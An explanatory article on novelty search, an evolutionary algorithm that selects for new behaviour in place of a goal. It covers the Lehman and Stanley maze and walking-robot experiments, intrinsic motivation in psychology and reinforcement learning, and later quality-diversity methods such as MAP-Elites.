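# Novelty search and intrinsic motivation without a scalar reward

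## Reward, fitness and intrinsic motivation

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm, a computer procedure that breeds candidate solutions over many generations, loosely modelled on natural selection. Most such algorithms favour the candidates that come closest to a goal, but novelty search ignores the goal and favours candidates that behave differently from those it has already tried. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described the method in 2008. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), a fuller account, reported that novelty search beat goal-directed search on two simulated robot tasks.

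Some researchers see novelty search as both an engineering tool and a model of how living things adapt without maximising a reward. They think it may also explain how an agent could develop its own motivation. Judging these claims requires terms from reinforcement learning, evolutionary computation and psychology. The three fields use similar words for different things, and much of the disagreement about novelty search comes from these differences.

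### Agent, environment and reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error. The standard model separates the agent, which learns and makes decisions, from the environment, which is everything else. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, describes the interaction between agent and environment as a loop. At time t the agent receives a description of the current state, Sₜ, and chooses an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a numerical reward, Rₜ₊₁, and enters a new state, Sₜ₊₁, where it chooses again.

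A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of such an environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. This probability depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described rather than a claim about the world, so the state must include everything from the past that still affects what happens next. It can include memories, or the fact that the agent has just been surprised. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the agent's most recent observation and action.

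Their worked example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot registers two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose a completed search yields three cans on average and a wait yields one, and suppose a search begun on a low battery has an even chance of draining it. A robot with a low battery that looked only one step ahead would wait. Waiting brings 1, recharging brings 0, and searching brings ½ × 3 − ½ × 3 = 0. Over two steps the answer changes: recharging and then searching brings 3, while no plan that starts with waiting or searching averages more than 2. Reinforcement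 learning aims at this longer-run total. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and learning means adjusting the policy so that the expected sum of rewards grows. (Where the loop has no natural end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, to keep the sum finite.)

The reward is a scalar, a single number, even when the state is a long list of sensor readings. If a robot should find cans, spare its battery and avoid bumping into people, its designer has to combine all of those aims into that number. Richard Sutton generalised this practice into the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues trace the statement to 2004 and set out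 the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold. Sutton and Barto are more cautious in their chapter. They accept that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to decide, and they ask the reader to look for exceptions as an exercise.

In the chapter, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's motors, an animal's muscles and the reward itself. An animal presumably computes its rewards inside its body, but the theory places that computation outside the agent because the reward defines the task, and the agent must not be free to redefine it. This convention bears on whose motivation a reward expresses, since it implies that no reward comes from the agent, even one computed inside the animal's body.

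Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning borrows its central idea from reward processes in animals but leaves the source and nature of the rewards unspecified. An engineer wrote the reward for the can-collecting robot, but nobody wrote one for a bee.

### Evolutionary algorithms and deception

An evolutionary algorithm can produce a capable robot without any individual robot learning anything. It starts with a population of candidates, often random. Each candidate might be a list of numbers that sets the connection strengths in a small neural network that steers the robot. The algorithm tests every candidate and scores the result with a fitness function, which usually measures how close the candidate came to the objective. It keeps high scorers as parents and discards most low scorers (selection). It then copies the parents with small random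 changes (mutation) and often mixes the numbers of two parents (crossover). The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

Fitness, like reward, is a single number to be maximised. A reinforcement learner receives its reward at every step and changes its behaviour in response, whereas a candidate in an evolutionary algorithm typically never receives its fitness score. The algorithm uses the score after the trial to decide which candidates to copy.

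The engineer's fitness function also differs somewhat from the biologist's fitness. A biologist who calls an organism fit means, roughly, that it tends to leave offspring, and no one has chosen a target for it in advance. Lehman and Stanley describe the fitness function as a metaphor for the pressure to adapt in nature, but the function has an objective that someone set before the search began, and nature may have no such objective.

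An objective often helps a search, but it can mislead when the path to it passes through solutions that score badly. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the direct approach, but it makes no progress. To get free, one first has to push them together, which seems to trap them more firmly. A fitness function that rewarded distance between the fingers would give its worst score to this necessary move. An evolutionary algorithm guided by that function would discard every candidate that pushed and keep refining those that pulled. It would end at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although a far better solution exists elsewhere.

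Lehman and Stanley informally define a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. They contrast this with David Goldberg's original 1987 definition, under which a problem is deceptive if small genetic "building blocks" that look good separately do not combine into the best solution. The informal definition is easier to apply, but it is very loose. It does not specify what counts as reasonable, and it covers fitness functions that give no direction at all as well as those that give the wrong one. It also attributes failure to the objective almost by definition, although Lehman and Stanley grant that a poor choice of representation, parameters or search operators can make a search fail too. The finger trap illustrates a narrower and more useful definition, in which deception occurs when following the fitness function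 leads the search away from the objective.

Deception differs from misstating the goal. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and still lose the game, because the designer rewarded the wrong thing. In the finger trap, the distance between the fingers correctly measures success at the end, but it is misleading along the way.

Researchers disagree about how common deception is, but not about whether it occurs. Lehman and Stanley cite some who thought its importance overstated, and one, Darrell Whitley, who concluded that the only challenging problems are those with some degree of deception. Evolutionary computation has many remedies for it. Fitness sharing makes similar candidates compete with each other, which spreads the population out. Incremental evolution takes the population through a series of increasingly difficult tasks, which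 works if the designer already knows the intermediate steps. Lehman and Stanley object that such methods still rely on the objective for guidance, though it may provide little. They proposed ignoring the objective and selecting for new behaviour instead.

### Intrinsic motivation in psychology and in AI

Searching for new behaviour with no further goal can be compared to curiosity, the standard example of what psychologists call intrinsic motivation. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, Ryan and Deci (2000) define intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". The distinction concerns the reason for an action, which may not be visible from outside. Two students may work equally hard at the same homework, one because the subject interests her and the other because he wants a parent's approval.

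The idea of intrinsic motivation came out of experiments on animals. Many species explore and play even when no food or other reinforcement follows, which was hard to explain with the two dominant psychological theories of the mid-twentieth century. B. F. Skinner held that rewards motivate all behaviour, and his critics answered that some activities are rewarding in themselves. Clark Hull traced all behaviour to physiological drives such as hunger, and his critics responded by proposing innate psychological needs. Ryan and Deci take this second approach, based on needs, and name competence, autonomy and relatedness to others.

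Since reasons are hard to observe, psychologists devised a behavioural test of intrinsic motivation. Participants work on a task, some for a reward and some not. The experimenter then says that the task is over and leaves them alone with it and several distractions. The longer they choose to spend on the task, the more intrinsic motivation the experimenter credits them with. Using this test, psychologists found that rewards can reduce intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci cite a meta-analysis they co-authored in which virtually every type of expected, tangible reward for performance had this effect, though they acknowledge that the issue has been hotly debated. Their explanation is that a reward makes people feel that the cause of their behaviour lies outside them.

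The term entered reinforcement learning early this century. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, took it over from psychology in the hope of building agents that would acquire a stock of reusable skills before anyone set them a particular task. In the process the meaning shifted. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows the shift within a few lines: the review quotes Ryan and Deci's definition and then introduces a special reward signal, R_int. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the common recipe for using such a signal:

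r = λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext

Here r_ext is the reward for the task, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between them. For the office robot, r_ext would count cans, and r_int might be larger in rooms the robot has rarely visited. The robot then learns to maximise the sum of r, as before.

Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" to describe why an individual acts, whereas in AI the phrase usually names a term in the reward, and the two can differ. The robot that maximises r does everything for the same formal reason, whether the reward came from a can or from an unfamiliar room. The formula also doesn't reproduce the effect of rewards on human volunteers. A large r_ext can outweigh r_int while it lasts, but nothing in the equation reduces r_int after the experimenter withdraws the payment. A defender of the AI usage can reply that Skinner's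 critics also spoke of a reward in the activity, and that r_int gives that reward a number. This is a fair answer to Skinner, but it fits Ryan and Deci less well, because they hold that a person's sense of acting freely helps sustain the motivation.

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) distinguishes whether a motivation is intrinsic, which depends on why the agent acts, from whether the reward originates inside the agent. Ryan and Deci, for example, class working to avoid guilt as extrinsic motivation, even though the guilt is internal to the person. The AI literature does not always keep the two apart. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden facts about the environment. Taken literally, this definition would include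 a robot's reward for cans, provided the robot counted them with its own camera. To exclude such cases, the definition must also require that the drive not come from an outside task.

*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) defines intrinsic motivations by what they do, as processes that can drive an agent to acquire knowledge and skills when extrinsic motivations are absent. This definition leaves open whether the process involves a reward, which matters here because novelty search does not reward its candidates for being curious. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward signals lie on a continuum, with no hard and fast features separating them.

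### Generations and lifetimes

Barto and his co-authors reached that conclusion by thinking about evolution, which introduces a second timescale. Belikov mentions experiments in which bumblebees rolled small balls about with no external reward. What a bee gets out of this now is a separate question from why such bees exist. They may exist because ancestors that handled unfamiliar objects became more dexterous and left more offspring, but that would not make offspring the bee's reason for rolling the ball. Ryan and Deci likewise argue that exploratory behaviour in general clearly brings adaptive benefits, but that animals do not appear to engage in it for the sake of those benefits.

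The usual way to connect the two timescales is to treat evolution as the source of the motivations that drive learning within a lifetime. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, a study of human adults, hypothesizes that intrinsic motivations evolved because they drive an animal to acquire knowledge and skills that later help it survive and reproduce. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to curiosity, which gives no immediate selective advantage but leads to skills that do. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, go further and treat the reward function itself as shaped by evolutionary pressure. Selection across generations then determines what an animal finds rewarding, and the animal learns during its life how to get it. Belikov reasons that because nature defines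 no reward function for organisms, evolution must have produced preferences of some kind.

Novelty search does not fit neatly into this scheme. It works on the slower timescale, across generations, and selects for difference from earlier behaviour. The candidates need not be curious. Each may be a fixed controller that carries out one routine, learns nothing during its trial and has no record of what other candidates have done. A population of such controllers can show a great variety of behaviour even though no single member explores anything. Any drive towards novelty in that case seems to belong to the selection procedure.

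Still, such a search might eventually produce individuals that explore, since an agent that can vary its own behaviour has more ways to be different. Could selecting only for difference produce a drive to explore, and would that drive be the agent's own?

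## How novelty search works

Novelty search came out of artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated worlds and let digital organisms evolve in them. Many of them hoped for open-endedness, the capacity of a process to keep producing new things without a final goal. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1992, self-copying programs competed for the resources of a virtual computer. Parasitic programs evolved, followed by programs immune to them. In Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld, simulated creatures moved around a flat world and began to flock and forage, although Yaeger had not programmed either behaviour. The organisms in both worlds had no objective beyond surviving and reproducing. But according to Lehman and Stanley, innovation in such worlds eventually slowed, and researchers commonly concluded that the worlds needed to be more detailed and lifelike.

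The artificial-life researcher Russell Standish had written that the problem of open-endedness comes down to asking when an evolving system will keep producing novel forms. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley suggested that if that is all open-endedness means, a programmer can select for novelty directly, in any task, without building an artificial world. They acknowledged that this view of open-endedness departs from the more widely accepted definition, which requires a lasting supply of adaptive traits. A process can produce novelty forever without producing anything useful. For example, their 2011 paper describes how, after a maze robot has reached the goal, the search can go on breeding robots that stop at slightly different spots.

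### Complexity without a drive towards it

The proposal also drew on a debate in biology about why the most complex organisms have become more complex over time. In his 1994 article *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, Stephen Jay Gould argued that this could have happened without any general tendency towards complexity. Life began near what he called the "left wall", the lowest complexity a living thing can have. Lineages that began there had room to change only towards greater complexity, so more complex creatures occasionally appeared, while most life remained bacterial. Gould cited two early studies, of mammal vertebrae and of the suture lines on ammonite shells, which found no tendency to favour complexity within those groups.

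The biologist Michael Lynch (2007), in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity*, objected to explaining almost every feature of living things as an adaptation. As Quanta Magazine (2024) describes the mechanism he has in mind, chance strongly influences which genes survive in a small population, and selection is correspondingly weak. Genomes then tend to accumulate duplicated genes and extra DNA, some of which seems to make complex bodies possible.

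Lehman and Stanley concluded that selection pressure can block innovation, much as a deceptive fitness function does, and that evolution may innovate most when the pressure eases. They presented novelty search as a faster version of this passive process because it actively favours organisms that differ from existing ones.

The biology supports only part of that argument. Thomas Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, explains that biologists call a trend passive when no consistent bias pushes lineages in general towards complexity. Selection may still act on every lineage, favouring complexity in some and simplicity in others. Lehman and Stanley cite Miconi for the point that selection restricts the search, but he also argues that under the right conditions selection produces growth in complexity that would be impossible without it. Working complex systems are so rare among possible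 arrangements of parts that random change alone would seldom find one.

An experiment in PolyWorld also counts against a purely passive account. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) compared parallel simulations with and without natural selection, holding the other population and genetic statistics constant. It found that evolution "can and does select for complexity increases", in this case in the creatures' neural activity. Lehman and Stanley themselves call the passive view controversial. The dispute affects novelty search's standing as a model of nature, but not whether it can solve engineering problems.

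### Selecting for unusual fitness

An earlier algorithm, the Fitness Uniform Selection Scheme (FUSS), also does not treat higher fitness as always better. FUSS, which Marcus Hutter described in *Fitness Uniform Selection to Preserve Genetic Diversity*, favours candidates whose fitness is unusual for the population, whether high or low. It picks a fitness value at random from the range present in the population, then copies a candidate with that fitness or the nearest to it. If 98 candidates have a fitness of 3, one has a fitness of 2 and one has a fitness of 1, FUSS picks each of the three values equally often. The two candidates with lower fitness, which an ordinary algorithm would probably discard, are therefore chosen as parents two-thirds of the time.

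Hutter gave an example in which those oddities matter. A candidate can have up to two features, and its fitness is 3 with neither, 1 or 2 with only one, and 4 with both. The problem is deceptive because gaining the first of the two features needed for the best solution lowers fitness. If each feature occupies a small fraction Δ of the possibilities, ordinary selection needs on the order of 1/Δ² trials, no better than random search. FUSS needs between 4/Δ and 5/Δ because it keeps breeding from the candidates with one feature. For Δ = 0.01, ordinary selection needs roughly 10,000 trials and FUSS needs 400 to 500.

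In practice, FUSS still tends to favour highly fit candidates, because it favours rare candidates and highly fit ones are usually rare. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* (Hutter and Legg, 2006) defines the distance between two candidates solely as the difference between their fitness values, |f(i) − f(j)|. If fitness is distance from a goal, two robots that stop ten metres from it on opposite sides count as identical, even if they arrived by unrelated routes. Hutter and Legg knew that dissimilar candidates could count as similar, but accepted this because the measure requires no knowledge of the particular problem. Lehman and Stanley, who describe FUSS as a search for novel fitness scores, compared behaviour instead.

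### The algorithm

To turn an ordinary evolutionary algorithm into novelty search, a programmer only has to replace the fitness function with a measure of novelty and add a record of past behaviour.

1. Run each candidate in the task. A maze robot, for example, starts from a fixed point and moves until its time runs out.
2. Record its behaviour characterisation, the chosen description of what it did. For the maze robot this could be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
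3. Compute its novelty score, the average distance from its behaviour to the nearest behaviours in the current population and in the archive, a stored record of earlier behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared.
4. Select the candidates with the highest scores as parents, and breed from them by mutation and crossover.
5. Add a candidate's behaviour to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold, ρ_min.
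6. Repeat with the offspring. Check whether any candidate has reached the goal, but use the answer only to decide when to stop.

The novelty score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x, k is the number of neighbours to count, and dist is the chosen measure of difference between two behaviours. A high score means that few earlier candidates behaved in a similar way. (Lehman and Stanley print the sum as starting from i = 0, but their description in words calls for k neighbours.)

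In the 2008 experiments, k was 15 and the archive threshold adjusted automatically. If 2,500 trials passed without a new entry, the threshold fell by 5 per cent, and if more than four behaviours entered in that time, it rose by 20 per cent. Every candidate also had a 0.1 per cent chance of entering regardless of its score. The archive discourages the search from returning to behaviours it has already found, which a random walk can do.

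A candidate's score depends on what other candidates have done, so a behaviour scores lower as it becomes more common. The score doesn't show how to reach an unexplored region, so mutation must produce a new behaviour by chance before selection can favour it.

The programmer decides what counts as a difference in behaviour. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this measure biases the search and must suit the task, as a fitness function must. They described maze robots by their final positions because the task was to reach a position. A description based on wheel speed would have produced robots with varied wheel speeds, and perhaps none that crossed the maze. So although the algorithm ignores the location of the goal, the behaviour characterisation can still reflect the programmer's knowledge of what kind of goal it is.

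### A worked example

Suppose robots move on an open plane, each robot's behaviour characterisation is the point where it stops, and k is 2. The archive contains (1,1), (2,1) and (8,7). The goal is at (2,3), but the novelty score does not depend on it. To keep the sums short, the example compares candidates only with the archive.

One candidate stops at (2,2), one unit from the goal. Its nearest neighbours are (2,1), at a distance of 1, and (1,1), at about 1.41, so its score is about 1.21. Another stops at (9,3), seven units from the goal. Its nearest neighbours are (8,7), at about 4.12, and (2,1), at about 7.28, so its score is about 5.70. A fitness function based on distance to the goal would select the first candidate, but novelty search selects the second. A robot that stopped on the goal would score about 2.12, still less than the second candidate.

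Now suppose the archive contains (9,3) and a later result, (9,4). Another robot that stops at (9,3) has neighbours at distances 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5. A robot at (2,2) still scores 1.21 and now ranks above it. A robot on the goal also ranks above it, so selection again favours the goal over (9,3), even though the score doesn't use the goal's location.

However, it does not have to do so. A robot that continued to (15,3) would score about 6.04, well above the score of one that reached the goal, and on an open plane a robot can always go further.

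### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley used NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT) in their experiments, a method for evolving neural networks that Stanley had already developed with Risto Miikkulainen. NEAT starts with small, simple networks and alters their structure as well as their connection strengths. In the maze experiment, an offspring had a 0.5 per cent chance of gaining a unit and a 10 per cent chance of gaining a connection. NEAT labels each new piece so that crossover can line up the matching parts of two parents. It also groups structurally similar networks into species and reduces the competition between them, which gives a new structure time to improve before competing with established ones.

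Each network steered a simulated robot through a two-dimensional maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that detected the direction of the goal, so it could sense the goal even when selection did not depend on it. Each run lasted 400 time steps, and a robot that finished within five units of the goal counted as a solution.

Both mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal. In the medium maze, a robot could improve on a dead end by going partway along a more difficult, winding path. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through areas of much lower fitness before finding a solution.

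Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of NEAT that differed in how they selected parents. The first selected for novelty in the robot's final position, and the second for closeness to the goal. The third assigned fitness at random, to check whether novelty search was merely random search. All three used the same settings, including a population of 250, and each ran 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

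| Maze | Selection | Runs that found a solution | Mean trials to a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Fitness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Fitness | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | not given |

The number of trials varied widely between runs, and the standard deviation for novelty search on the medium maze (20,447) was larger than the mean. The threefold difference from fitness-based search was still statistically significant. On the hard maze, novelty search almost always succeeded, while selection for closeness to the goal did no better than random selection.

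NEAT already includes fitness sharing, a standard remedy for deception, but the fitness-based version still got stuck. Lehman and Stanley infer that maintaining diversity is not enough. However, their result applies only to diversity of network structure, the kind NEAT protects, and networks with different structures can still drive a robot into the same dead end.

Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so their experiment shows that ignoring the goal can help when rewarding progress toward it misleads the search. They did not test how often this happens in other tasks.

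### Why ignoring the goal might help

It may seem that a search with no direction would have to try everything. Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why it doesn't.

Their first reason is that a very large number of genomes produce only a small number of behaviours. NEAT can keep adding to a network without limit, so there are infinitely many possible networks, but a robot in a closed maze can only stop somewhere inside the maze. Networks that bring it to the same spot count as having the same behaviour, so novelty search does little to explore the differences between them.

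The 2011 paper repeats the maze results and adds five variations on the hard maze, several of which test this explanation. In one variation, Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated final positions in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two to about 16.8 million by 16.8 million, with 40 runs of each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. With the worst grid, four by four, the search could distinguish only 16 behaviours and took 117,107 trials on average, about three times the original figure. In another variation, they limited the archive to the 250 most recent entries, and all 40 runs succeeded, in 38,324 trials on average. The search evidently doesn't need a fine-grained or complete record of where robots have been.

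Novelty search needs the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, so that robots could wander into unlimited empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 runs out of 100. Fitness-based search solved it in 2, which was not a significant difference. A robot in the closed maze can reach a new place only by getting better at avoiding walls. In the open maze, it can score just as well by leaving at a slightly different angle, which is the problem of the robot at (15,3) in the worked example. So novelty search succeeded in the closed maze partly because the walls made novelty hard to achieve without some skill at navigation.

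The second reason is that the search runs out of new simple behaviours. Early maze robots hit a wall and stop. Hitting a different wall counts as new at first, but eventually a robot has to avoid the walls to do something new. Lehman and Stanley argue that NEAT strengthens this effect because it starts with small networks, which can produce only simple behaviour, and adds complexity gradually. The search therefore tends to find simple behaviours before complex ones.

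To test this, Lehman and Stanley made the space of behaviours much larger by recording a robot's position up to 200 times during a trial, so that a list of up to 400 numbers characterised its behaviour. Performance did not drop significantly, even though the search could have spent all its time on pointless variations of the same journey. They think this is because chaotic wandering generally requires a large network, so NEAT finds it late.

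That explanation is plausible, but growth from small networks may not be essential, at least when the behaviour characterisation is simple. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze result in 2009 with an algorithm that started with randomly structured networks and did not use NEAT's method of protecting genetic diversity.

Novelty search depends more on which behaviours the characterisation treats as alike than on how much detail it contains. In their last variation, Lehman and Stanley used fitness as the characterisation, which made novelty search very similar to FUSS. Robots that stopped at equal distances from the goal were now treated as the same, even if they were on opposite sides of a wall. A robot that had started along a useful path could therefore score low on novelty because another had stopped at the same distance in a familiar dead end. Novelty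 search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs with this characterisation. This was still significantly better than ordinary fitness-based search, which the paper reports as succeeding in 4 of 40 runs here but 3 of 40 in the main results.

### The walking robot

Mazes have obvious dead ends, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder task that was not designed around a trap. They evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. The robot's joints had six axes, two at each hip and one at each knee, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. A trial ended early if the robot fell.

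Random controllers fall over almost at once, and so do their slightly altered offspring. A controller that swings its legs rhythmically is closer to walking, but a fitness function based on distance gives it a lower score if the swinging makes it fall sooner. Lehman and Stanley did not build in symmetry or a rhythm, or make the task easier at first, as other researchers had often done to help evolution past this stage.

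Fitness-based search scored each robot by the square of its distance from the starting point. Novelty search recorded each robot's displacement once a second and compared the resulting lists, so an unfamiliar way of falling scored as well as an unfamiliar way of walking. Each method had 50 runs with a population of 500.

Controllers evolved by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, significantly farther than the 2.88 metres for those evolved by fitness-based search. The best novelty run reached 13.7 metres and the best fitness run 6.8 metres. Only three of the 50 fitness runs produced a walk of more than four metres. About 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40 per cent of the fitness runs ended with walks of fewer than four steps.

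Novelty search was less consistent, however. The standard deviation of its distances was 2.57 metres, compared with 1.04 for fitness-based search, so a typical novelty run covered much less distance than the best one.

The novelty score used the robot's position at every second of the trial, whereas the fitness function used only its final distance. Lehman and Stanley defend the comparison by arguing that a fitness function could not use the intermediate positions without favouring a particular style of walking. That is reasonable, but some of the improvement could still have come from the richer description of behaviour, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of dropping the objective. They also did not report a control with random selection for this task, although they had for the mazes.

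Novelty search produced smaller networks in both tasks. Its walking controllers had 88 connections on average, compared with 273 for fitness-based search, and its solutions to the medium maze had 25, compared with 67. Lehman and Stanley suggest that deception makes compact solutions harder for fitness-based search to find. In the maze, the difference may also be due to fitness-based search taking about three times as many trials to find a solution, since NEAT keeps adding connections while it searches.

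### The limits its inventors saw

Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search is "not a panacea" and warn against concluding that it is better than search with an objective. They expected it to suit tasks with three properties: a deceptive fitness function, an intuitive way to describe behaviour, and an environment that limits what a candidate can do. Pattern classification lacks such an environment. Physics constrains a robot's behaviour, but nothing comparable limits how a program can mislabel a set of pictures.

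The 2008 paper more boldly proposed that a program could learn checkers against a world-class opponent by finding new ways to lose until it ran out of them and found a way to win. The paper offered this as an illustration and did not test it, and the open maze gives some reason to doubt it. There may be far more ways to lose at checkers than any search could exhaust, and many of them may require no skill.

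For tasks without natural walls, the 2011 paper suggests that the programmer could add a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail threshold that a candidate must meet before it may reproduce. Novelty search also does not select for better solutions, so a robot that reaches the goal clumsily is under no pressure to improve unless a better performance also happens to be new. Lehman and Stanley expected that it would often be best to find a rough solution through novelty and then refine it with an objective, or to select for novelty and fitness together. In Mouret's maze experiments, selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but selecting for both found more exact ones.

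## How evolutionary computation extended the idea

Novelty search can produce useless novelty in open spaces, and it puts no pressure on a solution to improve. Later algorithms addressed these weaknesses mostly by restoring part of an objective. How much they restored matters for the claim that novelty search shows adaptation working without a reward. Novelty search has no explicit objective, so a later algorithm that succeeds using a performance score is weaker evidence for that claim.

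### A pass mark for novelty

Lehman and Stanley had already tested the minimal criterion in 2010, in a method called minimal criteria novelty search. A candidate that fails the criterion, for example by stopping outside the maze, leaves no offspring, however new its behaviour. Candidates that pass compete on novelty as before, and passing by a wide margin gives no extra advantage.

In the previous section's worked example, robots on an open plane could always find new places to stop by going further from the goal. Suppose the programmer now adds a criterion that they must stop inside the square from (0,0) to (10,10), which limits the space as walls would. A robot that stops on the goal still scores only 2.12, well below the score of about 7.16 for one that stops in the empty corner at (2,9). But the square is finite, so each behaviour that enters the archive leaves less unexplored space.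 The search should therefore eventually reach the area near the goal, as long as mutation can produce a robot that gets there.

In two maze-navigation experiments by Lehman and Stanley, this method found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or fitness-based search. Two mazes are a narrow test, but the result is consistent with what happened when they removed the walls.

The method's only objective is a threshold, which is difficult to set. If no candidate in the first generation passes, the search is random until one does. If nearly every candidate passes, the threshold does little to narrow the search. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, identified how strict this threshold is as a neglected factor in open-endedness. They also saw the minimal criterion as a different picture of evolution,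 in which organisms must complete some minimal task to reproduce, rather than primarily compete for the highest fitness. Some researchers have since built that picture into a definition of adaptation.

### Competition within a niche

A threshold does not reward improvement once a candidate has passed it. Ordinary fitness does, but it compares every candidate with every other, so one successful type can drive out the rest. In 2011 Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search with local competition, which scores a candidate both for its novelty and for how many of its nearest neighbours it outperforms. For example, a slow, heavy walking robot competes with other heavy robots, not with light, fast ones.

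Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, name this method as one of their inspirations. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), replaces the shifting neighbourhoods with a fixed grid. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features in which the robots should vary, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells, and each cell holds the best robot found so far whose features fall within its ranges.

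The search starts by placing random candidates in the cells that match their features. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the occupant, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy enters the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the occupant, which the search then discards.

The smallest useful grid has four cells. Suppose the random start has produced a short, light robot with a speed of 3 and a tall, heavy one with a speed of 1, leaving the other two cells empty.

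| Step | Parent (speed) | Offspring (speed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, light (3) | Short, heavy (0.5) | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Short, light (3) | Short, light (2.5) | Loses to the occupant, which has a speed of 3 |
| 3 | Short, heavy (0.5) | Tall, heavy (2) | Replaces the occupant, which had a speed of 1 |
| 4 | Tall, heavy (2) | Tall, light (5) | Fills an empty cell |

In step 2, MAP-Elites discards a robot that is faster than two of those it keeps, because that robot competes only with the other short, light robot. The fastest robot at the end descends from the slowest, which MAP-Elites kept because no other robot was short and heavy. An algorithm that bred only from the fastest robots would have discarded the slowest at once.

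MAP-Elites chooses parents at random from the occupied cells, without using a novelty score. It keeps any solution that lands in an empty cell, but a solution that lands in an occupied cell must outperform the current occupant to replace it. The algorithm therefore uses a full quality measure, but only to compare solutions within the same cell. Researchers call algorithms that look for many different behaviours and the best example of each "quality-diversity" algorithms.

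Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better single solution than leading search algorithms, even though it divides its effort among many cells. They explain that a solution for one cell may be easier to reach by altering the solution in another, a process they call goal switching. They describe their paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo all of its experiments, so its figures deserve some caution. Further evidence comes from the Innovation Engine, a related system that evolved pictures that an image-recognition network would confidently assign to various classes. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) report in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that the ancestors of a successful picture in one class had often been the best pictures in other, seemingly unrelated classes.

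A MAP-Elites grid can still fill up. Some combinations of features may be impossible for any robot, and once the search has found good robots for the rest, it can only refine them, because MAP-Elites does not add new features or tasks.

### Mazes that evolve with their solvers

One way to keep a search from running out of new problems is to evolve the problems along with the solutions. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) bred a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that tried to solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze in the current population, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. This rule excluded impossible mazes without scoring how good each maze was.

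A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them, and the mazes grew more complex during the run. The system used no archive or behaviour characterisation, so it did not reward difference. New forms accumulate because mutation keeps producing them and many of them meet the criterion.

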